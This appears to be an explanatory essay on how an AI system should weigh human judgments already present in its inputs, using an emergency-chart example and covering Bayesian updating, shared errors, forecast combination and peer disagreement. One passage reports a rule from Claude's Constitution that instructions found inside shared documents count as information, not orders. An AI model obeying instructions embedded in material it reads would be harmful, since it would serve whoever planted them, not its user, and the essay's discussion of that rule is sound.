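# How much weight an AI should give to human judgments already in its inputs

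## Human judgments in the material an AI reads

A prior judgment is a conclusion that a person reached earlier and left in the material an AI system reads. Medical records, code reviews, labelled datasets and case files contain prior judgments. An AI assistant that is given such material and asked to assess the same patient, code or document has to decide how much the earlier conclusion should influence its own.

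Suppose a doctor pastes an emergency chart into an AI assistant and asks for the most likely diagnosis. The patient is 71, has had heart failure for years, had a hip replaced three weeks ago and arrived short of breath. The pulse is 118 and the oxygen saturation is 87%. BNP, a blood marker used to check for worsening heart failure, is low. D-dimer, a blood test used to help detect clots, is high. Near the top of the chart, the triage nurse has typed "likely heart failure".

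The results fit a pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in the lungs, better than the nurse's explanation. A model that repeats the nurse's line gets this patient wrong, but that doesn't mean a model should ignore such lines. The nurse saw the patient and may have noticed swollen legs, or may remember that the same patient came in six times last year, each time because of the heart. The chart may not mention either fact. The pulse, the blood results and the operation are the model's own evidence, meaning what it can assess for itself in the same material. The nurse's line may add information from outside that evidence, but the quality of that information is uncertain.

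### Data, conclusions and instructions

"Pulse 118" is raw data, the record of a measurement. "Likely heart failure" is a conclusion somebody drew from data. "Give me the most likely diagnosis" is an instruction.

Whether a human judgment counts as data or as a conclusion depends on the reader. A radiologist's report is a conclusion about an image, but a ward doctor who never opens the image uses the report as data. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) checked intensive-care notes for errors against reference standards that included radiology reports and consultants' recommendations as well as laboratory values. For an AI, the practical test is whether it can examine what the person looked at. If it has the image, it can treat the report as a prior judgment and check it, but otherwise the report is the best evidence it has.

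An instruction from someone entitled to give it calls for compliance, whereas a conclusion can be true or false. If a doctor asks an AI for a diagnosis and trained staff have already written "likely heart failure" in the patient's notes, the doctor wants to know whether that is true. The note is evidence of heart failure because trained staff write it more often about patients who have the condition than about patients who don't. How much more often they write it determines how strong the evidence is.

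*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, makes a related distinction. It classes shared documents, search results and tool outputs as "conversational inputs", and says Claude should treat any instructions inside them as information. If a user shares an email that contains orders, Claude should take the orders into account without carrying them out. Claude should also judge how reliable an input is, trusting a well-established programming tool and doubting a low-quality website. A nurse's note falls somewhere between the two in reliability.

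On this view, a chart line such as "start furosemide", a drug for heart failure, is a sign that somebody was confident enough in the diagnosis to treat it, not a command to the assistant. The doctor can also make the diagnosis a premise of the task, for example by saying, "Cardiology has confirmed heart failure, so write the discharge letter on that basis."

### Conclusions nobody states, and conclusions somebody pasted

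Some human judgments are explicit, such as a diagnosis, an approval on a code change or a "spam" label, while others are implicit. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* points out that clinicians often order laboratory tests because they suspect something. The pattern of missing tests may also carry clinical context. In the opening case, the D-dimer order shows that someone had thought of a clot. If nobody had ordered the test, its absence would not show whether a doctor had considered a clot and dismissed it or had never thought of one.

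Urgency is another cue. According to the Radiological Society of North America's *Cognitive Biases in Diagnostic Radiology*, a scan marked critical makes the radiologist more suspicious of an acute finding. Earlier notes can have the same effect. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025), researchers trained classifiers to predict the label on a chest X-ray from the patient's previous discharge summaries alone. They used the output as a pre-test probability, the chance of a finding before anyone looks at the image.

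Wording is the hardest cue to interpret. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, give the example of a doctor who writes that local recurrence of a cancer is unlikely. The doctor may never have considered recurrence and may have written the line to tell colleagues that the patient kept asking about it. A model may take it to mean that the doctor is actively considering recurrence. How a case is described can also change a model's answer when the clinical facts stay the same. In one case from *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), 8 of 11 models chose Pick's disease when the account was in a clinical voice, and 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia when it was in a "cultural voice".

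Even an explicit conclusion may not have been reached by the person who signed the note. Clinicians copy text from one note to the next, often to cope with the documentation load. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) analysed about 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. Half of the duplicated text came from the author's own notes and half from other people's.

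Grattan and colleagues studied how copying affects the accuracy of notes in one hospital's intensive care unit. Copied text rose from 42% of the trainee doctors' notes in 2017 to 56% in 2022. One reviewer checked the copied text in 173 of the 2022 notes. The "assessment and plan" section, where doctors record their conclusions, contained copied text in every note, and in 46% of the notes some of that text came from another author. The reviewer found at least one error in the copied text in 86% of the notes.

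That last figure overstates how often a copied conclusion is false, because 61% of the errors were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving. The temporal errors, 11% of the total, matter more for an AI reader. One note recorded that a patient's blood oxygen measure had "improved today" and that the team was stopping dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart. That was true when first written, but it was copied, with the word "today" still in it, after the measure had fallen and the team had restarted the drug.

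A diagnosis that appears in five consecutive notes may be the view of five doctors, or a judgment one doctor made once that was then repeated. RSNA lists a related habit among human readers called diagnostic momentum, in which they uncritically adopt a diagnosis that someone suggested in an earlier report or referral.

### How a language model takes in a chart

A large language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer of the network updates those lists with information from other tokens in the sequence. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A patient's pulse, a nurse's note and a doctor's question all go through the same process. Nothing attached to a token records who wrote it or how often that person is right.

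Chat software wraps each message in a template, with special markers where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin and end. These markers don't separate the parts of a single turn. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026), which uses the Qwen3 model's template, puts both the supplied text and the instruction about it in the user's turn. Only the plain word "Text:" introduces the supplied text.

*Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested 20 models on 300 editing tasks in which the user pastes a text and then types a stray remark on the line below. Every model sometimes worked the remark into the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. For example, when a user typed "I barely slept last night" below a technical question, one model added a sentence about a sleepless night to the question. Putting a blank line before the remark did not significantly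 reduce the error rate of any model, but putting explicit markers around the pasted text did so for 19 of the 20. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 19.0% to 2.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 32.0% to 11.7%. These tasks involved editing rather than weighing evidence, but a model that loses track of where the user's words begin is likely to have trouble working out which lines of a medical chart a nurse wrote.

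Without a built-in mark of reliability, a model has to rely on the wording around a claim, and small changes in that wording can have large effects. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, placed a wrong answer before each of 500 multiple-choice questions and varied only its label. GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer 80.2% of the time after "Reference:", 72.4% with no label and 11.4% after "Example:". It got 85.4% of the questions right when no answer was planted, so in many cases it gave up an answer it could have reached unaided. Adoption fell to nearly zero on arithmetic problems, where a model has to derive the result, so wording seems to matter most where a model can reuse the supplied claim.

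A model may also recognise the more reliable source without using that information. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave 13 models two conflicting reports along with each source's track record, then swapped the track records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but the swap did not change its choices at all. GPT-6 Sol identified it every time, and its choices reversed completely, a shift of 100 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7's choices shifted by 33 points. When little else separates two sources, even a slightly better track record is a reason to side with one of them, so a complete reversal is easier to defend than no change.

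Repetition can mislead an AI into giving too much weight to a diagnosis that was simply copied through five notes. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on conflicting statements about invented people and places. Most preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals, but when a social media user's version appeared twice under the same name, all 13 favored it. The test required an immediate choice without step-by-step reasoning, and the models are older than today's best, so a current assistant may do better.

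### Copying and discarding

An assistant can fail by copying a wrong judgment, as it would if it answered "heart failure" in the opening case. Liu and colleagues observed a mild form of this. They had an AI model add an unsupported "possible" diagnosis to real hospital records, then had other models summarise the stay. Their main model included the added diagnosis in its summary in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis commonly accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. It nearly always kept the word "possible" or a similar qualifier. Such a summary is arguably faithful to the record, but the next reader will see the suspicion in both the record and the summary.

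An assistant can also fail by discarding a correct judgment. If the BNP in the opening chart were borderline and the D-dimer only slightly raised, as it may well be after surgery, the nurse's knowledge of the patient might be the best guide available. But a model that has learned to distrust triage lines would look for a clot. Zhang and colleagues warn against both errors when they describe good judgment as neither accepting the latest information nor blindly keeping a prior answer.

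Making a model copy fewer human errors can make it discard correct judgments more often, and vice versa. Suppose the model's own reading disagrees with the note on 100 charts, and the note is right on 60 and the model on 40. Always following the note would copy 40 errors, while never following it would discard 60 correct judgments. A general instruction to be more sceptical of earlier diagnoses would reduce the copied errors but increase the discarded judgments. To reduce both, the model needs information that helps it tell good notes from bad ones, such as who wrote the note, when, and what that person had seen.

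Partial deference means moving part of the way towards a prior judgment. It is calibrated when the size of the move matches how informative the judgment is, given the information the model already has. Working out how far to move requires a way to describe how good a judge is.

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the judge correctly identifies. If 100 patients have worsening heart failure and the nurse notes it on 80 of their charts, the nurse's sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the judge correctly leaves out. If the nurse also notes worsening heart failure on the charts of 10 out of 100 patients who don't have it, the nurse's specificity is 90%. A nurse who noted it on every chart would have 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, so the note would be useless as evidence.

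Calibration is how well stated confidence matches outcomes. A doctor is well calibrated at 70% if about 70 in 100 of the patients they give a 70% chance of heart failure turn out to have it. The nurse's "likely" expresses confidence without a number, so the model has to guess what this nurse means by it.

A second opinion is a further judgment on a case that someone has already judged, as when another pathologist examines the same tissue slide. The assistant in the opening case is giving a second opinion. If it only repeats what the nurse wrote, the doctor will believe there are two opinions when there is only one.

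Anchoring is a pull towards a value or conclusion seen first that is stronger than the evidence it provides would justify. The physician Dan Ly, in the interview *Cognitive Biases Can Influence Doctors’ Decisions*, gives a 1970s experiment as an example. Participants spun a wheel and then guessed how many African countries belonged to the United Nations, and those who spun a low number guessed much lower. The number on the wheel was not evidence about the answer, so any movement towards it was anchoring. But because a triage line usually provides some evidence, movement towards it doesn't prove anchoring until someone finds out how strong that evidence was.

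*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined a setting very close to the opening case. It covered 108,019 emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals by patients with known heart failure who were short of breath. In 4.1% of the visits, the triage nurse mentioned heart failure in the recorded reason for the visit. After adjustment for differences between the patients, doctors tested for a lung clot in 8.8% of visits with the mention and 13.4% of those without. The tests they did order came about 15 minutes later when heart failure was mentioned. Doctors found a clot during 0.08% of visits with the mention and 0.23% of those without. Yet within 30 days the rates of diagnosed clots were nearly equal, at 1.2% with the mention and 1.1% without, so the mention seems to have been of little use in predicting who had a clot.

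The evidence is good but not conclusive. Clots are rare, and the 30-day figures are uncertain enough that the risk could be about a fifth lower among patients with the mention, which would justify some drop in testing. Patients who blame their heart may also tell both the nurse and the doctor, so the doctor could be responding to the patient rather than to the written line. As a remedy, Ly and colleagues suggest showing physicians the patient's general signs and symptoms rather than a specific diagnosis. That might well have helped the patient in the opening case, but it would also withhold what the nurse knew about the swollen legs and the six earlier admissions, unless somebody recorded those as data.

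## How much weight an earlier judgment deserves

A triage note that reads "likely heart failure" is evidence, and probability theory can quantify its strength. A yes-or-no judgment changes the odds of a diagnosis by a factor that depends on how often the person who made it is right. A numerical judgment, such as an estimate of how well a heart pumps, goes into a weighted average. In both cases, the weight the judgment deserves also depends on whether the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

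### Yes-or-no judgments

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a condition that affects 10% of patients has odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of an opinion is how many times more probable the opinion is if the condition is present than if it is absent. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the two:

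posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the human's opinion × likelihood ratio of the AI's reading

The prior odds are the odds before either opinion, and the posterior odds are the odds after both. Multiplying the two opinions' likelihood ratios is valid only if the human's and the AI's errors are independent given the truth. Among patients who have the condition, the AI must be equally likely to miss a case whether the human caught it or missed it. The same must hold for false alarms among patients who don't have the condition.

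Suppose the condition affects 10% of patients. A human reader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 calls a patient positive. The reader makes that call for 80% of patients with the condition and 10% of those without it, so the call has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.10, or 8. The AI, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85, reads the same patient as negative. It gives a negative reading to 15% of patients with the condition and 85% of those without it, so its reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18.

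- With the AI's reading alone, the odds are 1/9 × 0.18, which is a probability of about 2%.
- With the human's opinion alone, they are 1/9 × 8, or about 47%.
- With both, they are 1/9 × 8 × 0.18, or about 14%.

Counting patients gives the same result. Out of 2,000 patients, 200 have the condition. The human flags 160 of them, and the AI misses 24 of those 160. The human also wrongly flags 180 of the 1,800 patients without the condition, and the AI clears 153 of those 180. In total, the human flags and the AI clears 177 patients, and 24 of them, or 14%, have the condition.

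At 14%, the AI should still think the condition is unlikely, but the human's opinion has raised the probability about sevenfold, which could justify another test if the condition is dangerous. The opinion would need a likelihood ratio above 51 to make the condition more likely than not, which at the same sensitivity means a false-alarm rate below about 1.6%.

The doctor's opinion multiplies the odds by 8 whatever the AI's starting estimate, but the change in percentage points depends on that estimate. The opinion moves an AI from 2% to 14%, and would move an AI with no reading of its own from 10% to 47%. A fixed rule such as "go halfway towards the doctor" therefore can't be right in general.

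A person may also write a probability, such as "70% likely", which already includes their own starting estimate. If a doctor began at 10% and ended at 70%, the evidence they saw multiplied the odds by 21. If they began at 30%, it multiplied the odds by only 5.4. An AI that multiplies its own odds by the doctor's final odds, instead of by this factor, counts the base rate twice.

*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan et al., 2021) applied this kind of calculation to image classification. It combined a person's label with a classifier's probabilities by using a confusion matrix, a table of how often the person gives each label to images of each true class. On average the combination made fewer errors than either alone, and it could improve on the person even when the classifier was less accurate.

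The method assumes independent errors. According to *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026), that assumption describes an idealised setting in which neither party can see the other's output. An AI that reads "likely heart failure" before it interprets the blood results is outside that setting, because the note may already have influenced its interpretation.

### Shared errors and double counting

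Two readers can have the same sensitivity and specificity as before and still make many of their mistakes on the same patients. Suppose the AI wrongly flags 90 of the 180 healthy patients whom the human wrongly flags, and misses only 12 of the 160 sick patients whom the human catches. If their errors were independent, the AI would wrongly flag 27 and miss 24.

| Human's opinion | AI's reading | Chance of the condition, independent errors | Chance of the condition, shared errors |
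|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 83% | 62% |
| Positive | Negative | 14% | 12% |
| Negative | Positive | 12% | 11% |
| Negative | Negative | 0.4% | 1.2% |

In this example, shared error changes the answer a great deal when the note agrees with the AI's own reading, but barely changes it when they disagree. An AI is therefore more likely to misjudge a note that confirms its reading than one that contradicts it.

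Agreement between independent judgments can be strong evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and raise a false alarm on 1% of healthy patients. One flag raises the probability that a patient has the disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the AI's flag merely repeats the doctor's, the probability stays at 6.5%.

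An AI can make the same mistake with copied notes. Suppose the human's "positive" appears three times in the chart because colleagues carried it forward. An AI that treats the three lines as independent opinions multiplies the odds by 8 three times, a factor of 512 instead of 8. Its probability rises from 14% to 56% with the second line and to about 91% with the third, when it should stay at 14% because nobody has looked at the patient again.

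Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of partly dependent opinions provides only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. For n equally accurate numerical estimates, where every pair of errors has correlation r, that smaller number is n/(1 + (n − 1)r). At a correlation of 0.5, three estimates are worth 1.5 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth fewer than two.

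Double counting can also happen with a single note. If a doctor wrote "likely heart failure" because of a high BNP, an AI that sees the same BNP and counts both the result and the note has counted the result twice. Amin and colleagues study this error, which economists call correlation neglect, in doctors who receive advice from an AI. In their model, a doctor who neglects the overlap can make worse decisions with an informative AI's advice than without it. The same mathematics applies to an AI that receives a doctor's judgment.

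### Numerical estimates

Suppose an AI and a doctor each estimate a patient's ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. The AI's estimate is 40% and the doctor's is 60%. The AI's typical error, a, is 10 percentage points and the doctor's, h, is 15. (Typical error here means the standard deviation of the errors.) Neither tends to be too high or too low. If the combined estimate gives a weight of w to the doctor and 1 − w to the AI, its average squared error is

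w²h² + (1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·a·h

Here r is the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the least error:

w = (a² − r·a·h) / (a² + h² − 2r·a·h)

| Correlation of errors | Weight on the doctor | Combined estimate | Typical error of the combination |
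|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 46% | 8.3 points |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 43% | 9.8 points |
| 2/3 | 0 | 40% | 10 points |

The formula comes from economic forecasting. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, with weights that depended on each set's past errors. They found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set.

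Amin and colleagues' model helps explain why the doctor's weight falls to zero. In it, each estimate is an average of equally informative clues. If one clue alone gives a typical error of 30 points, an AI with nine clues has a typical error of 10 and a doctor with four has a typical error of 15, as in the example. If they share no clues, the doctor's estimate gets 4/13 of the weight, or 0.31, because the doctor has four of the 13 clues. If the AI already has three of the doctor's four clues, the correlation is 0.5 and the weight is 0.14. If the AI has all four, the correlation is 2/3 and the weight is zero, because the doctor's estimate adds no information.

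Amin and colleagues define the overlap coefficient as the share of clues in an incoming opinion that the recipient already has. The reason for the AI to move towards the doctor's estimate is private evidence, meaning the clues that only the doctor has. The AI benefits even more if the doctor writes those clues down. Suppose the doctor has four clues and the AI already has three of them. The doctor's estimate alone reduces the AI's typical error from 10 points to 9.8. If the AI could see the fourth clue, it could average it with its own nine and reduce the error to 9.5.

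Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues point out in *The forecast combination puzzle* that both weights lie between 0 and 1 only when the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, which here is 10/15, or 2/3. Above 2/3, the formula gives the doctor a negative weight. At a correlation of 0.8, that weight is −0.24 and the combined estimate is 35%, which is further from the doctor's 60% than the AI's 40% is. This can make sense if both tend to err in the same direction and the doctor errs further, because the doctor's estimate then shows which way the AI is wrong.

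An AI would need to know the correlation very precisely before it moved its estimate away from a doctor's on these grounds. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) explains that restricting such weights to the range from 0 to 1 introduces a small bias but makes the result much less variable. For an AI reading a chart, zero is a sensible minimum weight for the doctor's judgment.

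### What raises and lowers the weight

A note deserves more weight if its writer examined the patient, because the writer may have seen something that the chart leaves out, like the swollen legs in the opening case. Researchers who compare human judgment with formulas use the term "broken leg" cases for those in which a person correctly spots an algorithm's error. The term comes from an example by the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema but doesn't account for the leg he has just broken.

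An earlier judgment also deserves more weight if the person who made it is known to have judged similar cases well. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) describes Roger Cooke's method for combining expert judgments. Each expert gives a probability distribution over possible outcomes, and the method sets the expert's weight by comparing those distributions with what actually happened, regardless of the expert's seniority or confident tone. The record has to cover the same kind of case, since a doctor who reads straightforward scans well may do much worse on ambiguous ones.

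An earlier judgment deserves less weight when it relies on evidence the AI also has, though two observers can notice different things in the same image. In an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart), a cardiologist may see signs that the AI misses, and those signs are private evidence even though both had the whole scan. The judgment deserves no weight only when the AI has extracted everything from the scan that the cardiologist did.

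An earlier judgment also deserves less weight if it was made in haste. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) describes a friend who can't think straight in hot weather. If you expected beforehand that the friend would be the mistaken one in 80% of hot-weather disagreements, you should be 80% confident that the friend is mistaken when one occurs, however good the friend's judgment is on other days. Similarly, if the human reader's specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.70 at the end of a crowded shift, the likelihood ratio of a positive opinion falls from 8 to 2.7. The opinion then raises the AI's estimate from 2% to 5% instead of 14%.

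When a judgment is older than the latest results, an AI should ask what its author would have concluded with those results in hand. In a similar case from Elga, a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5% without knowing that you have been seeding the clouds. If you trust the forecaster's judgment, you should adopt the probability the forecaster would give after learning about the seeding, instead of the 5%. For a note that predates a D-dimer result, this means multiplying the note's likelihood ratio by that of the new result. If the patient's condition may have changed since the note was written, the AI should also move the note's ratio closer to 1.

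The right weight also depends on which model receives the opinion. Kawada and Kellis (2026) found in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that the same evidence can help a weaker model and harm a stronger one.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have long debated a simplified version of this problem, in which two equally able people study the same evidence, reach opposite conclusions, and must decide how far to revise their views after learning that they disagree. Thomas Kelly (2006) calls two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equal in general qualities such as intelligence and thoroughness, and have had equal exposure to the relevant evidence and arguments.

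Elga defends the equal weight view, which says you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. Suppose you and a friend, whom you consider just as good a judge, watch a horse race, and you think Horse A won while your friend thinks Horse B did. If you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right, then after many such disagreements you could conclude that your friend had made most of the mistakes and that you were the better judge, even though you had learned nothing about who won any of the races. Elga calls this reasoning bootstrapping and considers it absurd.

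Elga argues that the equal weight view lets you favor your own answer over one that seems ridiculous. In his example, you and a friend split a modest restaurant bill, and you calculate each share as $28 while your friend calculates $280. He says your confidence should match the chance you would have given yourself, before doing the sum, of being right if a disagreement arose in these circumstances. The circumstances include your friend's answer striking you as insane, and you would have expected to be right in most disagreements of that kind.

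In this form the view agrees with the odds calculation. In the worked example, the human's opinion is positive and the AI's reading is negative for 177 patients. The AI is right about 153 of them, so it should be 86% confident in its negative reading. Equal weight doesn't always mean 50%. If both readers had a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.85, a positive from one and a negative from the other would cancel out, leaving the probability at the base rate of 10%.

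Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view lets opinions crowd out the evidence behind them. Suppose your credence (degree of confidence) in a hypothesis is 0.2, your peer's is 0.8, and the evidence you share supports 0.2. If you both move to 0.5, you concede as much as your peer, who misread the evidence.

Kelly also describes two peers with credences of 0.7 and 0.9 when their evidence supports only 0.3. On the equal weight view, they should settle on 0.8, and that high confidence would be reasonable simply because they had learned each other's credences. Kelly finds it implausible that they could come to hold a reasonable belief so easily.

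Kelly's alternative is the total evidence view, on which what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and how you and your peer responded to it. An opinion is a piece of evidence, much like the colour of litmus paper, and there is no reason to count only opinions and ignore the other evidence.

Kelly also thinks that someone who has read the evidence correctly can't ignore the peer. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to many colleagues, who each independently judge it unsound. The mathematician should become less confident, because even people who reason well can't be certain they have done so in a particular case.

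Elga's bootstrapping argument does little damage to this view, because Kelly claims that you should favour your own answer only when the evidence supports it, not whenever a peer disagrees. In *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, Stewart Cohen replies to Kelly that something close to equal weight is correct. The dispute remains open. The difficulty, according to *More hope for conciliationism*, is that you seem to ignore part of your total evidence whether you revise your view or keep it.

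A nurse and an AI are rarely peers in the strict sense, because the nurse has seen the patient and the AI may have results that arrived later. When the AI can't see the nurse's reasons, the two views give similar advice about the evidence that only the nurse had. The AI has only the nurse's note in place of that evidence, and should treat it like a reading from an instrument with a known error rate. Kelly accepts that when your only evidence is other people's opinions, those opinions determine what you should believe, and the opinions of peers count equally.

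The two views differ on how to use the evidence that the AI and the nurse share. Suppose the AI has correctly read blood results that the nurse probably misread. On the total evidence view, the results still favour the AI's conclusion, so it should move less toward the nurse's view than their track records alone would suggest. On the equal weight view, the AI should set its detailed reasoning aside and ask who would usually be right in a disagreement like this one.

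The total evidence view is more convincing about what the evidence supports, but it is harder to apply, because an AI that has misread the results may be just as confident as one that has read them correctly. An AI can reasonably keep its own conclusion when it can check its work, as with a dosage calculation or a value it can compare with a printed reference range. For a faint shadow on a scan, the track records of the AI and the person who read the scan earlier are a better guide.

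Some descriptions of the equal weight view amount to averaging. Kelly, for example, describes an agnostic with a credence of 0.5 and an atheist with a credence of 0.1 who both move to 0.3. Elga says that his view does not in general call for simple averaging. For an AI reading a chart, averaging would often be wrong. Suppose two doctors, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, independently flag a patient whose starting chance is 10%. Either flag alone raises the chance to 47%, and averaging the two leaves it there, but together they raise it to 88% because the second flag corroborates the first. If the second doctor had adopted the first one's conclusion, 47% would be correct.

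Kelly makes the same point about philosophers who hold a view because their teachers held it, writing that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence." A student may well be right to trust the teacher, but the student's belief adds no evidence beyond what the teacher's belief already provided.

### The author's error rate and the overlap

Elga offers no method for rating an adviser's competence, which he calls a "huge, difficult, and domain-specific matter". An AI reading a chart usually has to guess how competent a note's author is, because the note rarely comes with the author's track record.

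Even a real record may be too short to determine how much weight an opinion deserves. Suppose a hospital has checked the human reader's opinions on 20 patients without the condition and found two false alarms. That matches the specificity of 0.90 in the worked example, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 1% to 32%. The likelihood ratio of a positive opinion could then range from 2.5 to 65, and the combined probability from 5% to 56%.

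An AI can't learn how reliable a doctor is by counting how often the doctor disagrees with it, because that would be the bootstrapping that Elga warns against. When they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the AI needs outcomes, such as a later scan or a confirmed diagnosis, to tell which.

It is usually just as unclear how much the evidence behind the earlier judgment overlaps with the AI's. "Likely heart failure" could rest on an examination, an earlier note or the same pulse and oxygen readings that the AI has. Amin and colleagues point out that the best possible decision requires the full joint distribution of the truth and the two opinions, including when the opinions tend to agree and when each is more likely to be right. It is safe to assume some overlap, since Scott Armstrong reports in *Combining Forecasts* that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly.

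Rough estimates of how accurate and how correlated judgments are can be worse than none. *Combining Economic Forecasts* (Clemen and Winkler, 1986) compared a simple average of four economic models' forecasts of growth in US gross national product with a formula that used the models' past errors and correlations. The formula had the larger mean squared error in seven of eight comparisons. For growth in the next quarter, before adjusting for inflation, its error was 25.3, against 18.2 for the average. A version that kept the accuracy estimates but treated the models' errors as independent had an error of 18.4, so most of the formula's extra error came from the estimated correlations.

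Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle. In *Forecast combinations* (2022), Wang, Hyndman and colleagues found it throughout more than 50 years of research. Claeskens and colleagues explain that estimating a weight adds error, which can exceed the gain from weighting. In the ejection fraction example with a correlation of 0.5, an uncertainty of about 0.15 in the weight is enough to cancel the benefit of consulting the doctor.

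However, an AI can't safely default to a simple average. Averaging works well when forecasters are similarly accurate, but in the ejection fraction example it would beat the AI's own estimate only if the correlation were below 0.25.

De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, considered a decision-maker who knows how good each source is but nothing about how the sources are correlated. If there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, such as treating a patient or not, the strategy with the best guaranteed result uses one source and ignores the others. This strategy guards against the worst possible correlation, so it is too pessimistic for an AI that has some idea of what the other person saw. In more general problems, the safest strategy can combine several sources.

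A small weight can do reasonably well when the AI doesn't know how much its evidence overlaps with the doctor's. Suppose it gives the doctor's ejection fraction estimate a weight of 0.15, whatever the correlation between their errors. The typical error of the combined estimate is 8.8 points if they share no evidence, 9.8 if the correlation is 0.5, and 10.1 if the AI has already seen everything the doctor saw. Ignoring the doctor would leave the error at 10, so in these cases the small weight lowers it by as much as 1.2 points and raises it by at most 0.1. But this assumes that the doctor's typical error is 15 points. If it were 25, and the AI had seen all of the doctor's evidence, the same weight would raise the typical error to 10.6.

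## How a first opinion moves human second readers

Doctors often reassess cases that a colleague has already judged, and researchers have measured how far the colleague's conclusion moves them. Radiologists call repeating a mistake from an earlier report an "alliterative error". *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* calls the underlying tendency "alliterative bias" or "satisfaction of report".

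*Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a cancer that may have been diagnosed late because radiologists relied on earlier reports. In 2015 a radiologist saw calcifications, which are small deposits of calcium, on a 43-year-old woman's mammogram and interpreted them as benign. In 2020 a different radiologist noticed that they had slowly increased in number and looked suspicious. A biopsy found ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. One case can't establish that the earlier reports caused the delay, because the calcifications might have looked harmless even to someone who had never seen a report. To measure the influence of an earlier opinion, researchers have to compare readers who see it with readers who don't.

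### Experiments with slides and mammograms

*Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with 149 dermatopathologists, doctors who diagnose skin disease from tissue samples. Each doctor read 18 biopsies, ranging from harmless moles to invasive melanoma. The researchers sorted the diagnoses into five classes of severity. At least 12 months later, each doctor read the same 18 cases again. Nobody told them that the cases were the same, according to UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?*. The two rounds produced 5,322 readings.

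In the second round, the doctors saw another dermatopathologist's diagnosis for a random subset of the cases. These diagnoses were real, but the researchers randomly chose whether to show one that was more severe or less severe than the doctor's own first-round answer. For the remaining cases, the researchers told the doctors that no earlier diagnosis was available. Those cases were the control, because people who read a difficult slide twice sometimes change their minds without seeing another opinion.

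Doctors who saw a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to raise the severity of their own as doctors who saw none (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73). Those who saw a less severe diagnosis were 1.38 times as likely to lower theirs (1.19 to 1.59). These figures are ratios, not the share of doctors who changed their answers. For example, if doctors who saw no diagnosis raised the severity of 20 in 100 of their own, those who saw a more severe one would raise about 30 in 100.

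Doctors were poor judges of their own susceptibility. Before the trial, 31% said that first opinions did not influence them at all, but they were influenced too. MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* reports that a more severe first diagnosis made these doctors 1.29 times as likely to raise their own, compared with 1.64 times for those who admitted to some influence, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two groups responded almost identically to less severe first diagnoses. Awareness of a bias may not be enough to remove it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* notes that debiasing procedures tested in other medical specialties failed to reduce diagnostic error.

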